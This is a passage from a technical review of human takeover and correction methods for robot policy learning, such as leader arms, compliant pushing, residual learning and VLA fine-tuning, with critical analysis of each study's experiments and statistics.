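Here $\tau$ is the motor torque and $\dot{e}$ is the difference between the speeds of the two joints. The gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the motors respond to differences in angle and speed, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reduce what the operator feels. If the robot hits a table and its joint stops 5 degrees short of the leader's, the leader's motor pushes back against the operator's hand. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the operator feels a fifth of the torque that the robot's motor applies. Poor alignment at takeover is dangerous because, under the second equation, a 20-degree mismatch produces four times the torque of a 5-degree one.

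While the policy is in control, the leader follows the robot, and stiff gains keep the difference between them small. When the operator takes over, the gains drop so that the leader is easy to move. The data collection follows HG-DAgger.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on picking up aluminum beams and putting them in a bin, and on carrying a beam to a more distant bin. The starting policies, trained on 12 and 10 demonstrations, succeeded 38.9% and 33.3% of the time. They then added either full demonstrations or the same number of episodes with takeovers. "Fine-tuned" policies kept training as new corrections came in, while "retrained" ones started from scratch on all the data.

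| Task | Total episodes | Demonstrations only | With takeovers, fine-tuned | With takeovers, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 24 | 61.1% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Picking | 36 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| Transport | 15 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Transport | 20 | 58.3% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

Takeovers did better in every row, but the tests were small. The picking test used 18 fixed placements, so the final gap between 66.7% and 77.7% is only two successful picks. The transport results are all multiples of one twelfth, so they may come from 12 attempts each. If so, the final difference is 11 successes against 7, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.15).

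Some of the improvement may also come from the choice of starting layouts. In the transport task, operators noticed which layouts the policy failed on and set up more of them, which they could also have done when recording full demonstrations. In the picking task, the team ran the policy until the operator had taken over three times for each of four kinds of pick, so the episode counts seem to leave out successful attempts, which the operator also had to watch.

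In a toy kitchen, the robot had to open a cabinet, take out a tomato, put it in a pot and turn the right dial. After 45 episodes, the policy trained with takeovers completed the whole task in 30% of tests, while the one trained only on demonstrations never did. People also controlled the robot for fewer steps in the dataset with takeovers. They controlled 52% of its steps, or about 10,800 if that percentage covers the whole dataset, compared with 25,694 for the demonstrations.

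These experiments compare takeovers with demonstrations, both recorded with the same leader arms, so they don't show that leader arms are better than other devices. Wu and colleagues compare devices only in a figure, which shows RoboCopilot's handle next to those of two earlier leader-arm systems, ALOHA and GELLO. They didn't have operators take over with each device.

### Cheaper and more sensitive leader arms

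In *HACTS*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a leader arm for less than $300 from small servo motors and 3D-printed parts. The leader follows the robot's joint angles while the policy is in control, and the operator switches to manual control with a foot pedal. They compare the leader to the steering wheel of an automated car, which turns with the wheels so that the driver can grab it at any time. Unlike RoboCopilot, HACTS doesn't pass the robot's forces on to the operator, so it also works with arms that can't measure force.

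The main experiments covered opening a box, putting a steamed bun in a steamer and turning over a mug. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations received either 50 more demonstrations or 50 episodes with takeovers. In one comparison, the operator always took over at a set stage of the task, whether or not the policy was failing. In that comparison, the policy trained with takeovers succeeded in 24 of 30 tests across the three tasks, and the policy trained with more demonstrations succeeded in 20 of 30. This difference could easily be chance.

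The gap was larger when the takeovers targeted specific weaknesses. With objects in positions where the starting policy had failed, takeovers led to 20 successes out of 30 and additional demonstrations led to 14. In positions that the original demonstrations hadn't covered, the results were 12 and 0. But the operators recorded the takeovers in those positions and the additional demonstrations elsewhere, so demonstrations in the same positions might have helped just as much.

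Xu, Zhao and colleagues also used HACTS for reinforcement learning, to teach a robot to close a trash bin. Success rose from 50% to 80% in 45 minutes, though with only ten test attempts each time. By the end, the average takeover lasted fewer than six steps, or less than 0.6 seconds. Poor alignment would be especially harmful in such short takeovers, because an operator who needs half a second to reorient would lose most of a 0.6-second correction, compared with 5% of a ten-second one. The researchers write that HACTS is more dexterous and precise than a SpaceMouse, but they didn't compare the two.

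A more recent design, JoyLo+ in *I3L* (2026), has touch sensors in its grips, so the operator can take over without pressing a button or moving the leader. Touching either grip gives the operator control of both arms, the torso, the base and the grippers together. This prevents the policy from moving one arm while the operator is correcting the other, but the operator can't let the policy keep control of an arm that is moving correctly. The parts for the two-armed version cost about $1,257.

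JoyLo+ also follows the angles the policy commands, while RoboCopilot's leader follows the robot's actual position. The two differ when the robot is pressing on something. An arm that receives only position commands presses when its target is a point it can't reach, and the force increases with the distance between the target and the arm's actual position. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, a target 1 cm below a tabletop produces a force of 10 newtons. If the leader matches the actual position, this distance shrinks to zero at takeover and the robot suddenly stops pressing, whereas a leader that matches the target keeps the robot pressing until the operator moves.

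### Aligning a hand by eye

*VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) uses the operator's own hand as the leader. A headset tracks the hand, and software finds the wrist pose and finger angles that best reproduce its shape and position on a simulated robot hand with ten degrees of freedom. The system can't move the operator's hand to match the robot's, so the headset shows a green or red overlay to indicate whether the two are aligned. Recording pauses when the tracked points on the operator's hand are, on average, more than 15 cm from the corresponding points on the robot.

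This threshold prevents completely misplaced recordings, but a mismatch of 10 cm would pass. The software also penalizes sudden changes in the wrist pose and finger angles, which should soften a jump at takeover. A physical robot might need a stricter limit because, unlike a simulated hand, it can cause damage.

VR-DAgger also differs from HG-DAgger in when the operator intervenes. The policy first attempts the task without a supervisor. If it fails, the operator watches short clips of the moments when the policy was most uncertain, chooses one and takes over from there. This gives them time to position their hand, because they don't have to take over while the robot is moving.

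The comparison condition used the same interface, but the operator watched the whole failed attempt and decided where to start the correction. Watching clips instead reduced the average time to collect a correction from 20.5 to 12.5 seconds for putting a pan on a burner, from 17.4 to 9.7 for opening a drawer and from 19.0 to 10.1 for turning a valve. With 50 demonstrations and 100 corrections, the policies performed about equally well under standard conditions. Those trained on corrections from clips succeeded in 72% of the pan tests, 97% of the drawer tests and 97% of the valve tests, compared with 67%, 97% and 99% for those trained on corrections from whole attempts. Because both conditions used the same interface, the time savings come from how operators found the moment to correct, and the experiment doesn't show whether a tracked hand is a better takeover device than a controller.

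### TRANSIC: recording the difference a correction makes

Another option is to change what the system learns from the correction. In HG-DAgger, the label is the operator's complete action. In *TRANSIC*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead recorded how far the operator had moved the robot from where the policy left it. They used these displacements to transfer policies trained in simulation to a physical arm that assembled parts of a small table.

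The operator corrected the arm with a SpaceMouse. Before each action, the software prompted the operator to choose on a keyboard whether to intervene. The robot waited for the answer, so a mistake couldn't get worse while the operator decided. As with Chernova and Veloso's method, this works only if the robot can pause, and it requires a decision at every step.

If $q^{\text{pre}}$ contains the joint angles before a correction and $q^{\text{post}}$ those after it, a second network learns to predict the residual

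$$a^R = q^{\text{post}} - q^{\text{pre}}$$

If the policy has moved a joint to 40 degrees and the operator moves it to 46, the residual is 6 degrees. A gate trained on the same data learns to predict when the operator would have stepped in. During testing, the robot runs without an operator. It follows the unchanged original policy and adds the predicted residual whenever the gate predicts an intervention.

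The team collected between 17 and 100 corrected attempts per task, most of which contained several corrections, and tested each task 20 times.

| Task | Corrected attempts | Corrections | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the tabletop into a corner | 20 | 62 | 100% |
| Picking up a table leg | 100 | 434 | 95% |
| Inserting the leg | 90 | 489 | 45% |
| Screwing it in | 17 | 58 | 85% |

TRANSIC's average success rate was 81%, which is 75% higher in relative terms than the rates of HG-DAgger and IWR and implies about 46% for these methods. Jiang, Wang and colleagues found that HG-DAgger and IWR tended to overwrite what the policy had learned in simulation, and they attribute TRANSIC's advantage to keeping the policy and the corrections separate. The learned gate worked about as well as having a person decide when to apply the residual, which gave a success rate of 82%.

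Lower-quality corrections reduced the average to 76%, which suggests the method tolerates some clumsiness. But insertion had by far the lowest success rate, even though it had the most corrections. A SpaceMouse may be a poor tool for demonstrating a precise insertion, or the task may be harder to learn. All the corrections came from the same device, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

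### Pushing the robot while the policy keeps running

In TRANSIC, as with the leader arms, the policy stops controlling the robot while the operator corrects it. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the policy keeps running during corrections. The operator holds a handle mounted near the robot's gripper and pushes the arm in the direction it should go. The arm gives way a little, like a spring, while still following the policy. The operator can therefore feel the motion the policy is commanding, and must push harder to make a larger correction.

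The controller's stiffness is about 1,000 newtons per meter. If the policy's target height is 10 cm and the operator pushes down with 10 newtons, the gripper moves to 9 cm. HG-DAgger would record "go to 9 cm" as the label, whereas this system records "1 cm below the policy's target". Pushing the gripper 5 cm off its path would take 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. This discourages large departures from the policy's path, which could lead to states outside its training data.

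When the robot later repeats such a correction without a person pushing, the same position command may press the gripper against an object with a different force. A sensor therefore records the contact force, and the label contains both a change in pose and a target force. The operator holds down a button to mark when the correction starts and ends.

A small residual network learns from the data, taking force readings as input and adjusting the policy's commands 50 times a second. For one of the two tasks, it also trains on the robot's uncorrected steps, labeled as zero change, which teaches it to leave the policy's commands unchanged. For the other task, the operator recorded some attempts while holding the handle throughout, even when hardly any correction was necessary.

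The tasks were to stand up books lying flat on a shelf and to stretch a belt over two pulleys. The starting policies, each trained on 150 demonstrations, succeeded 40% of the time on the book task and 20% on the belt task. After 50 corrected attempts, the new method reached 100% and 70%, respectively, with 20 tests per task.

Xu, Hou and colleagues also collected ordinary takeovers with the same handle. At the start of each correction, the software discarded the policy's remaining commands and set the stiffness to zero, so the operator had full control. The same kind of residual network, trained on these takeovers, succeeded 55% of the time with the books and 40% with the belt. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance for the books (20 successes against 11, p ≈ 0.001), but the evidence for the belt is weaker (14 against 8, p ≈ 0.11). Networks trained on takeovers sometimes made large, jerky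 movements, such as pulling the belt forcefully above the second pulley.

This is good evidence that the way control passes to the operator affects the policy, because the handle, the robot and the training method were the same. It applies most clearly to tasks where the robot is pressing on something, because cutting the stiffness to zero removes the force all at once. A leader arm that follows the policy's targets might avoid much of this problem. The method also requires someone to stand next to the robot and touch it, which rules out remote supervision.

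The training method also affected the results in the same experiments. Fine-tuning the original policy on the corrections alone made it worse by an average of 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt across the ways of collecting data. Retraining it on all the data hardly changed the results. Repeated rounds also did badly on the books. When the policy was updated after 20 attempts and then after every 10 more, the operator had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every test. A single round with the same total of 50 attempts gave the 100% result.

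### What comparisons of devices measure

Researchers have compared devices directly in remote-control studies that did not include takeovers. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people to control a robot arm with a VR controller and then a SpaceMouse. Two tasks were static, meaning people could do them in slow, separate movements. The dynamic tasks each required one continuous movement, either flipping an object in a pan or pulling a sheet of paper from under a bottle without moving the bottle.

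| | VR controller | SpaceMouse |
|---|---|---|
| First static task | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Second static task | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Flipping an object | 31.2% | 0% |
| Pulling out the paper | 50.9% | 33.3% |
| Usability (0–100) | 79.1 | 40.5 |
| Workload (1–7, lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.91 |

Success rates differed significantly only on the dynamic tasks, but people were faster with the VR controller on all four tasks, and 92% preferred it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the flipping result to how each device sends commands. The VR controller converts a quick turn of the wrist into an equally sharp command, while the SpaceMouse smooths it into a steady movement. Because the VR controller is so sensitive, quick pulls on the paper often exceeded the robot's speed limit and triggered a safety stop.

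All participants used the VR controller first, for safety reasons. Fatigue may therefore have hurt the SpaceMouse results, though practice with the tasks may have helped them. The researchers conclude that the VR controller produces better demonstrations, but they didn't record the robot's movements or train a policy, so they have no direct measure of data quality.

The best device also depends on the movement. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces for Primitive Manipulation* (2026), 23 people pushed buttons or turned knobs as often as they could in three minutes. They did better on the buttons with a VR controller and on the knobs with a 3D mouse, which they also found less demanding. By contrast, some of Zhou and colleagues' participants complained that the SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse, made rotation hard to control.

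The operator's position relative to the robot may also matter. In *DEX-Mouse*, Koh, Jung and colleagues (2026) had eight people control a robot hand with three devices. With all three, people reported a lower workload when the robot hand was on their own forearm than on a separate arm. The participants, too, were performing whole tasks rather than correcting a policy.

The following table separates what the studies measured from what they compared.

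| Study | Operators' speed, success or comfort | Trained policy | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No | Devices, without takeovers |
| *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces for Primitive Manipulation* | Yes | No | Devices, without takeovers |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | Demonstrations and takeovers |
| Xu, Zhao and colleagues | No | Yes | Demonstrations and takeovers |
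| Jiang, Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Training methods |
| Zurbrügg and colleagues | Collection time | Yes | Ways of choosing what to correct |
| Xu, Hou and colleagues | No | Yes | Pushing and full takeover, with one device; training methods |

None of these studies compares devices on takeovers with other factors fixed. In such an experiment, each operator would take over from the same set of failures with every device, in random order. Researchers would then train the same kind of policy on an equal number of corrections from each device. Simulation would make this fairly easy, since software can restore the exact state before a failure, as VR-DAgger already does. But the forces that people feel through a leader arm or a handle would be harder to test in simulation, and these may matter most in tasks like the book and belt experiments.

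## Corrections for fine-tuning vision-language-action policies

Many of the novices described so far learned one task from at most a few hundred demonstrations. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a much larger network that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. Developers pretrain it on recordings of many tasks, often thousands of hours in total, then fine-tune it on the task they need. By the time it receives corrections, it can already do much of that task. Training on these corrections can fix its remaining mistakes, but it can also damage skills the policy already has.

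### Chunks and forgetting

HG-DAgger's novice chose one steering angle and one speed at a time. Most VLA policies instead output an action chunk, a list of commands for the next second or two:

$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

The policies in Liu, Cheng and colleagues' (2026) *Recova*, for example, output $H = 50$ commands at a time, which cover 1.67 seconds.

Chunks make short corrections harder to use. In HG-DAgger, a correction of 60 steps yields 60 labels. If each label has to contain 50 consecutive human commands, the same correction yields only 11, and a correction shorter than 50 steps (1.67 seconds) yields none. Training can ignore the missing end of a chunk or fill it with the robot's actions after the hand-back, but filling it mixes the novice's actions into the label. When the operator takes over, the software also has to discard the remaining commands in the current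 chunk, or the robot will briefly continue the movement that the operator wants to stop.

Forgetting is a risk because fine-tuning changes weights that the policy uses for everything it does. The corrections for a clothes-folding robot might mostly show how to free caught sleeves, and hardly ever how to lift a shirt out of a basket. Training on them alone could make the robot worse at lifting. Something similar may explain why fine-tuning much smaller policies only on corrections made them worse in Xu, Hou and colleagues' experiments.

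### One round of fine-tuning

Each round follows the HG-DAgger cycle. For example, if a shirt-folding robot grips a sleeve together with the hem, the operator takes over, frees the sleeve, lays the shirt flat and hands back control. The system records the camera images, the instruction, the joint positions and the operator's commands. The developers mix the new corrections with the earlier data, retrain the policy and deploy it again.

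The mix of corrections and demonstrations matters because corrections are usually much scarcer. With 30 hours of demonstrations and one hour of corrections, an equal mix would use each correction 30 times as often as each demonstration. That can be too much weight on corrections for a policy that is already competent, and Fang and colleagues' equal mix sometimes did worse than demonstrations alone.

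Developers also have to choose which policy to start retraining from. Liu and colleagues continue from the previous round's policy, which takes one to three hours on eight graphics processors. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) return to the pretrained policy each time and fine-tune it on all the data collected for the task so far. They found that this helps to avoid drift over several rounds. It also takes a lot of compute, on average about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor, according to the conference version of the paper (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026).

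Training a second copy of the policy on an equal amount of new demonstrations would show most clearly what the corrections contribute. Jang and colleagues made this comparison for BC-Z, as did Wu and colleagues for RoboCopilot. None of the five VLA studies discussed here includes it in its main experiments, so the evidence comes from narrower comparisons.

### Folding clothes with HG-DAgger

In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply HG-DAgger to a two-armed robot that folds shirts, skirts, pants and towels. The policy has 6.6 billion parameters, and its pretraining used about 5,000 hours of recordings of two-armed robots. An operator takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal state. As in HG-DAgger, the system adds only the operator's part to the training data. Su and colleagues write the gate as

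$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(o_t) = g_t\,\pi_H(o_t) + (1-g_t)\,\pi_\theta(o_t)$$

with $g_t = 1$ while the operator is in control.

Su and colleagues' criterion for stepping in, "clearly suboptimal", is a lower bar than HG-DAgger's "unsafe", so the corrections should include awkward folds as well as imminent failures. Their equation also makes the operator respond to $o_t$, the same observation that the policy receives, whereas Kelly and colleagues let the expert respond to the full state. In practice, an operator standing next to the table may see a crease that the cameras miss. The recorded data pair each observation with a single command, and Su and colleagues don't explain how they build chunks that run past the point where the operator returns control.

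The fine-tuning data total 37 hours of demonstrations and corrections, but Su and colleagues don't state how much of each. They collected the corrections one garment at a time, in the order of the table below. They attribute the shrinking amounts to skills that carry over from one garment to the next, though the amounts may also have shrunk because a towel has a simpler shape than a shirt.

For each test, Su and colleagues dropped the garment into a basket, and the robot had five minutes to take it out, spread it on the table and fold it. They compared DeMaVLA with $\pi_0$, an existing VLA policy that they fine-tuned on the same tasks. Their average times count every failure as five minutes. The times per success in the last two columns exclude failures.

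| | Training data | Successes in 20 tests: $\pi_0$ | DeMaVLA | Time per success: $\pi_0$ | DeMaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 21.9 h | 18 | 19 | 94 s | 126 s |
| Skirt | 8.4 h | 19 | 20 | 51 s | 90 s |
| Pants | 3.7 h | 13 | 15 | 117 s | 141 s |
| Towel | 3.0 h | 11 | 20 | 162 s | 146 s |

DeMaVLA succeeded in 92.5% of the tests and $\pi_0$ in 76.3%. Nine of DeMaVLA's 13 additional successes were on towels, and the differences on the other garments are small enough to be due to chance.

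This comparison doesn't show what the corrections contributed, because Su and colleagues report no version of DeMaVLA trained without them. The two policies also differ in their networks and pretraining, and it is unclear whether $\pi_0$ trained on the corrections too. If it did, it trained on corrections of DeMaVLA's mistakes rather than its own. If it didn't, the corrections are only one of several possible reasons for the gap.

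Pretraining alone could explain a gap of this size. In a separate test on shirts, Su and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining and kept the fine-tuning data the same. The success rate was 55% with 500 hours of pretraining, 70% with 2,500 and 100% with 5,000.

### Fewer takeovers from round to round

*Recova* compares the same policy before and after rounds of human help. Liu and colleagues trained two-armed robots on four tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings on a peg by size, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding them. Each robot had one policy for the task and another for recoveries, such as pushing down a ring that is stuck on the tip of the peg. Both policies started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$.

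This system is largely robot-gated, like TimelyDAgger, because a vision-language model usually decides when to call the operator. The model checks the scene every ten seconds and typically takes another 4.5 seconds to answer. The operator can also take over at any time.

The operator's recordings also differ from HG-DAgger corrections. After a call, the arms return to their home pose. If the policy has merely stalled, the operator completes the task from there. If the policy has disturbed the scene, the recovery policy tries to repair it when it has learned a suitable recovery, and the operator demonstrates the repair if that fails. These recordings resemble ordinary demonstrations that start from unusual object positions more than corrections that begin mid-movement. Liu and colleagues also add the robot's successful attempts to the training data and leave out its failures.

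The table shows successes in 20 tests per task.

| | Pencil box | Rings | Drawing a tile | Discarding a tile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 23.8% |
| After DAgger fine-tuning | 14 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 77.5% |
| With recoveries during the test | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 87.5% |

The improvement from 19 to 62 successes in 80 tests is far too large to be chance. But it combines the effects of the operator's recordings and the robot's own successes, and additional ordinary demonstrations might also have raised such a low starting rate considerably. The further improvement from 62 to 70 successes when recoveries were allowed during the test is less certain (p ≈ 0.15).

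Liu and colleagues tracked takeovers over four rounds of data collection for the tile-drawing task. People took over in seven of the eight episodes in the first round and in none of the seven in the fourth. A decline this steep is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001), but seven episodes are too few to estimate precisely how often the robot would still need help. By the formula Kalra and Paddock use for accident-free driving, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence.

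A later session supports this caution. Four robots worked in parallel for 14 minutes, and the task policy completed 22 of 31 episodes. People were in control for 11% of the robots' combined time, or about six minutes. The takeover rate also depends on the recovery policy, which makes repairs that a person would otherwise have to make. In the fourth round, the task policy completed six of the seven episodes, so one ended with neither a takeover nor a success by that policy.

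### Scoring the robot's own experience

Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone can make a policy reliable and fast, because a takeover disrupts what the robot is doing, even expert operators vary in how well they correct it, and corrections do little for subtler qualities such as overall speed. DeMaVLA may be an example of the speed problem. Its successful folds took longer than $\pi_0$'s on three of the four garments, but the two policies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the corrections.

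Physical Intelligence describes a three-step method called Recap, in which a robot trains on demonstrations, is coached with corrections, and then improves from its own experience. According to the company, getting a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

To learn from its own attempts, the robot needs some way to tell good actions from bad ones. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is complete. Its output, the value $V$, is minus that number, and it is very low if failure seems likely. Each step costs 1, so the advantage of an action chunk compares the robot's progress with what the network expected:

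$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose that the network expects 400 more steps. After 50 steps of folding, it expects only 320. The advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = 30$, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectations. If the shirt slips and the network now expects 450 more steps, the advantage is $-50 - 450 + 400 = -100$. (The actual system rescales these values for each task.)

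Recap attaches the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to each chunk, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The policy trains on all the chunks, with these labels as an extra input. During use, the label is always "positive", to steer the policy toward actions that went better than expected. The second network isn't needed then, so the method doesn't slow the robot down.

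Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the second network predicts. This preserves DAgger's assumption that the expert is right, but any clumsy actions in the first second after a takeover are labeled positive too. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Recap scores each robot sample individually. Sirius drops a fixed window before each takeover, but Recap can keep a bad chunk from anywhere in an attempt and label it as bad, even if nobody intervened. Labeling it correctly depends on the value network detecting the mistake.

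Amin and colleagues applied the method to folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. It more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. In box assembly, each of the two rounds used 600 unsupervised attempts and 360 in which an operator could intervene. Successes per hour first dropped, then doubled in the second round.

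Some experiments show that Recap can work without corrections. In T-shirt folding, the robots collected 300 unsupervised attempts in each of two rounds, and successes per hour rose by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot started from a position in which it often failed and had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 unsupervised attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

The conference version also tests training on demonstrations and corrections without unsupervised attempts. On T-shirts and shorts, this did worse than using all three kinds of data. It is unclear which corrections this comparison used, since the T-shirt rounds described above had none. Amin and colleagues report that whether corrections or unsupervised attempts help more depends on the task, and that using both generally works best. This suggests that corrections help but doesn't show by how much,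 and no main experiment leaves out only the corrections.

### Corrections as limits on reinforcement learning

Treating every correction as good is a problem if operators are consistent in some respects but not others. When people insert a charger into a phone, they may all move it to the same place but hold the wrist at different angles. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed *BEE* around this difference. It leaves the VLA policy unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the policy's actions, much as TRANSIC did. TRANSIC's network imitates the corrections, whereas BEE's learns by reinforcement learning and uses the corrections to limit how far it may stray.

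A correction model learns from the takeovers. For each action $\tilde{a}$ that the VLA policy proposes, it predicts the action $\hat{a}^H$ that a person would take instead, and how much people's corrections vary in each dimension, for example for each joint. The adjusted action $a_\theta$ must then stay close to the predicted correction:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_{\theta,i} - \hat{a}^H_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

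Here $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma_i$ is the predicted standard deviation of the corrections in dimension $i$. Within this limit, training favors actions with a high value $Q$, the expected future reward, and penalizes moving far from the VLA policy's proposal.

For phone charging, Zhao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 and found that corrections varied about three times as much for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. A simplified example has only these two joints, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1. A deviation of 0.1 in the consistent joint gives $\rho = 0.5$, which exceeds the limit. The same deviation in the variable joint gives $\rho = 0.06$, which leaves room for training to improve that joint's angle. In practice, the limit works as an adjustable penalty, and the policy can still exceed it.

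The experiments covered three tasks on a physical robot and one in simulation. Each method used 90 robot episodes in total for each physical task and 45 for the simulated one. RLT is an existing reinforcement learning method that also uses corrections, while DSRL cannot use them. The table shows success rates over 60 tests per task.

| | Phone charging | Hanging up a snack bag | Aligning a cloth | Placing a bowl (simulation) | Average |
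|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA policy alone | 90.0% | 0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

For phone charging and the cloth, these figures cover only the final, most precise part of the task.

The comparison with RLT is the most informative about how to use corrections, because both methods started from the same VLA policy and had the same number of robot episodes and the same rules for stepping in. RLT stores the person's action in place of the VLA policy's proposal, so it loses the information about what the person was correcting. In a further test on the snack bag, BEE did much worse when the small network imitated raw corrections. These results favor BEE's way of using corrections, but they don't show how BEE would do without any corrections. DSRL can't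 serve as a control for this because it is a different algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues also tried plain DAgger fine-tuning on phone charging, and success fell from 90.0% to 63.3%. Over 60 tests, a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. The policy may have forgotten part of the task or learned the operator's inconsistencies. Knowing the share of earlier demonstrations in the training data would help to separate the two, but the description of the experiment doesn't give it. The result also comes from a single task on which the starting policy was already good. *Recova* reports large gains from DAgger-style fine-tuning of policies that initially failed most of the time.

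In BEE's training, the operator controlled 12% of the steps for phone charging, 17% for the snack bag, and 65% for the cloth. A control group with new demonstrations would be especially useful for the cloth task, because the operator was demonstrating most of the time. The VLA policies had started with 200 to 900 demonstrations per task, and the experiments don't show what another 90 would have achieved.

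### One rule from a few corrections

A person who sees an operator steer a mug around a coffee machine can work out the rule behind the correction and apply it to a different machine. A policy that copies the operator's commands needs many examples to learn that rule. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) try to infer such rules from a few corrections, without retraining the VLA policy.

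After each takeover, the operator also describes the problem in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model receives this description along with the movements of the relevant objects before and during the correction. It writes a short program that calculates a cost:

$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}})$$

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. For the mug, the gate might be 1 only near the plate, and the correction cost might be the mug's tilt. The last term favors progress on the task, so the robot doesn't keep the mug upright by never putting it down.

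The program's correction cost must then be higher on average just before a recorded takeover than during the correction. If it isn't, the vision-language model revises the program. OopsieRecover also learns a threshold for stepping in. It uses the lowest cost in the moments before any of the recorded takeovers in which the gate was active, whereas HG-DAgger's doubt threshold is an average over takeovers. Using the lowest cost makes OopsieRecover more likely to catch similar failures but also to step in unnecessarily, particularly if an operator took over early.

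Whenever the cost exceeds the threshold during use, the VLA policy proposes several action chunks. The system predicts how each would move the objects and chooses the one with the lowest cost. If three chunks would tilt the mug by 25, 10 and 4 degrees and are otherwise equally good, it chooses the third.

On three physical tasks, with three to six corrections each, OopsieRecover completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, Bahety and colleagues compared it with a version of HG-DAgger that fine-tuned the VLA policy on the same five to eight corrections per task. HG-DAgger improved success only in the exact situations where the corrections took place, while OopsieRecover also improved it with objects in new positions and in new scenes.

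This is a hard test for HG-DAgger. As described, the fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps on only the corrections, with no older demonstrations, and the policy could easily memorize so few examples. The results show that a handful of corrections is too little for this kind of fine-tuning, but they don't show how HG-DAgger would perform with the data mix that *DeMaVLA* uses.

A second experiment varied the number of corrections on the mug task, with 25 test scenes. OopsieRecover succeeded in 84% of them after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger succeeded in 28%. According to the paper's text, HG-DAgger had also received eight corrections at that point, but according to a figure caption it had received three times as many.

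VLS is the closest thing to a control without corrections. It also steers an unchanged policy, but derives its cost functions from the task description alone. It did poorly in simulation, which suggests that the corrections provided useful information. However, part of that information came from the operator's descriptions, which HG-DAgger didn't receive. Testing OopsieRecover with the descriptions but without the recorded movements would show how much the takeovers themselves added.

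Bahety and colleagues also tested whether a rule learned from a single correction, to avoid hitting the coffee machine's steam handle, carries over to new scenes. They deliberately drove the robot toward the handle in ten new scenes, and the system detected and prevented the collision every time. This test covers one kind of mistake, which is easy to express as a distance. The rules can't represent contact forces, so they would be of little use for a stuck plug. A person also still has to take over if none of the available action chunks contains a recovery.

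## Returning the robot to an earlier state before takeover

HG-DAgger's corrections start only at the takeover, so they show the novice how to recover from a bad state but not how to avoid it. With a robot arm, software can first move the robot back to where it was before the mistake, and the operator can take over from there. Zhu, Yao and colleagues did this on a two-armed robot with humanlike hands in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026). Each hand has 20 joints and each arm has seven, so one command contains 54 joint angles.

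### A five-second buffer

The system stores the last 5 seconds of the robot's state. If the operator judges that the novice is about to fail or do something unsafe, they choose a point in this window and the robot returns to it. For example, if the fingers started closing too early 3 seconds ago, the operator might return the robot to its state 4 seconds ago and demonstrate the right approach.

The window also has to cover the operator's reaction time. If the operator responds 2 seconds after a mistake becomes visible, they can go back at most 3 seconds before it became visible. This is enough to redo a bad grasp, but not to fix a mistake from much earlier in the task.

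Zhu and colleagues don't describe the path or speed of the robot's return, or what operators did about objects that had already moved. The buffer stores only the robot's state, so if the hand has knocked a marker 5 cm across the table, the marker stays there when the hand goes back. They collected no corrections for one of their five tasks, rotating a marker within one hand, because they couldn't restore the marker's position at takeover. A marker can roll and slip between the fingertips, so reversing the finger movements may not bring it back.

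In *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the operator puts the objects back by hand. The operator chooses how far back the robot should go, and a headset then shows the camera image from that moment as a guide for resetting the scene. The system also keeps the robot behavior that the operator undid. That behavior and the operator's correction provide a bad and a good example from the same starting state, or as close to it as the operator could reset the scene.

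### Aligning and blending the hands

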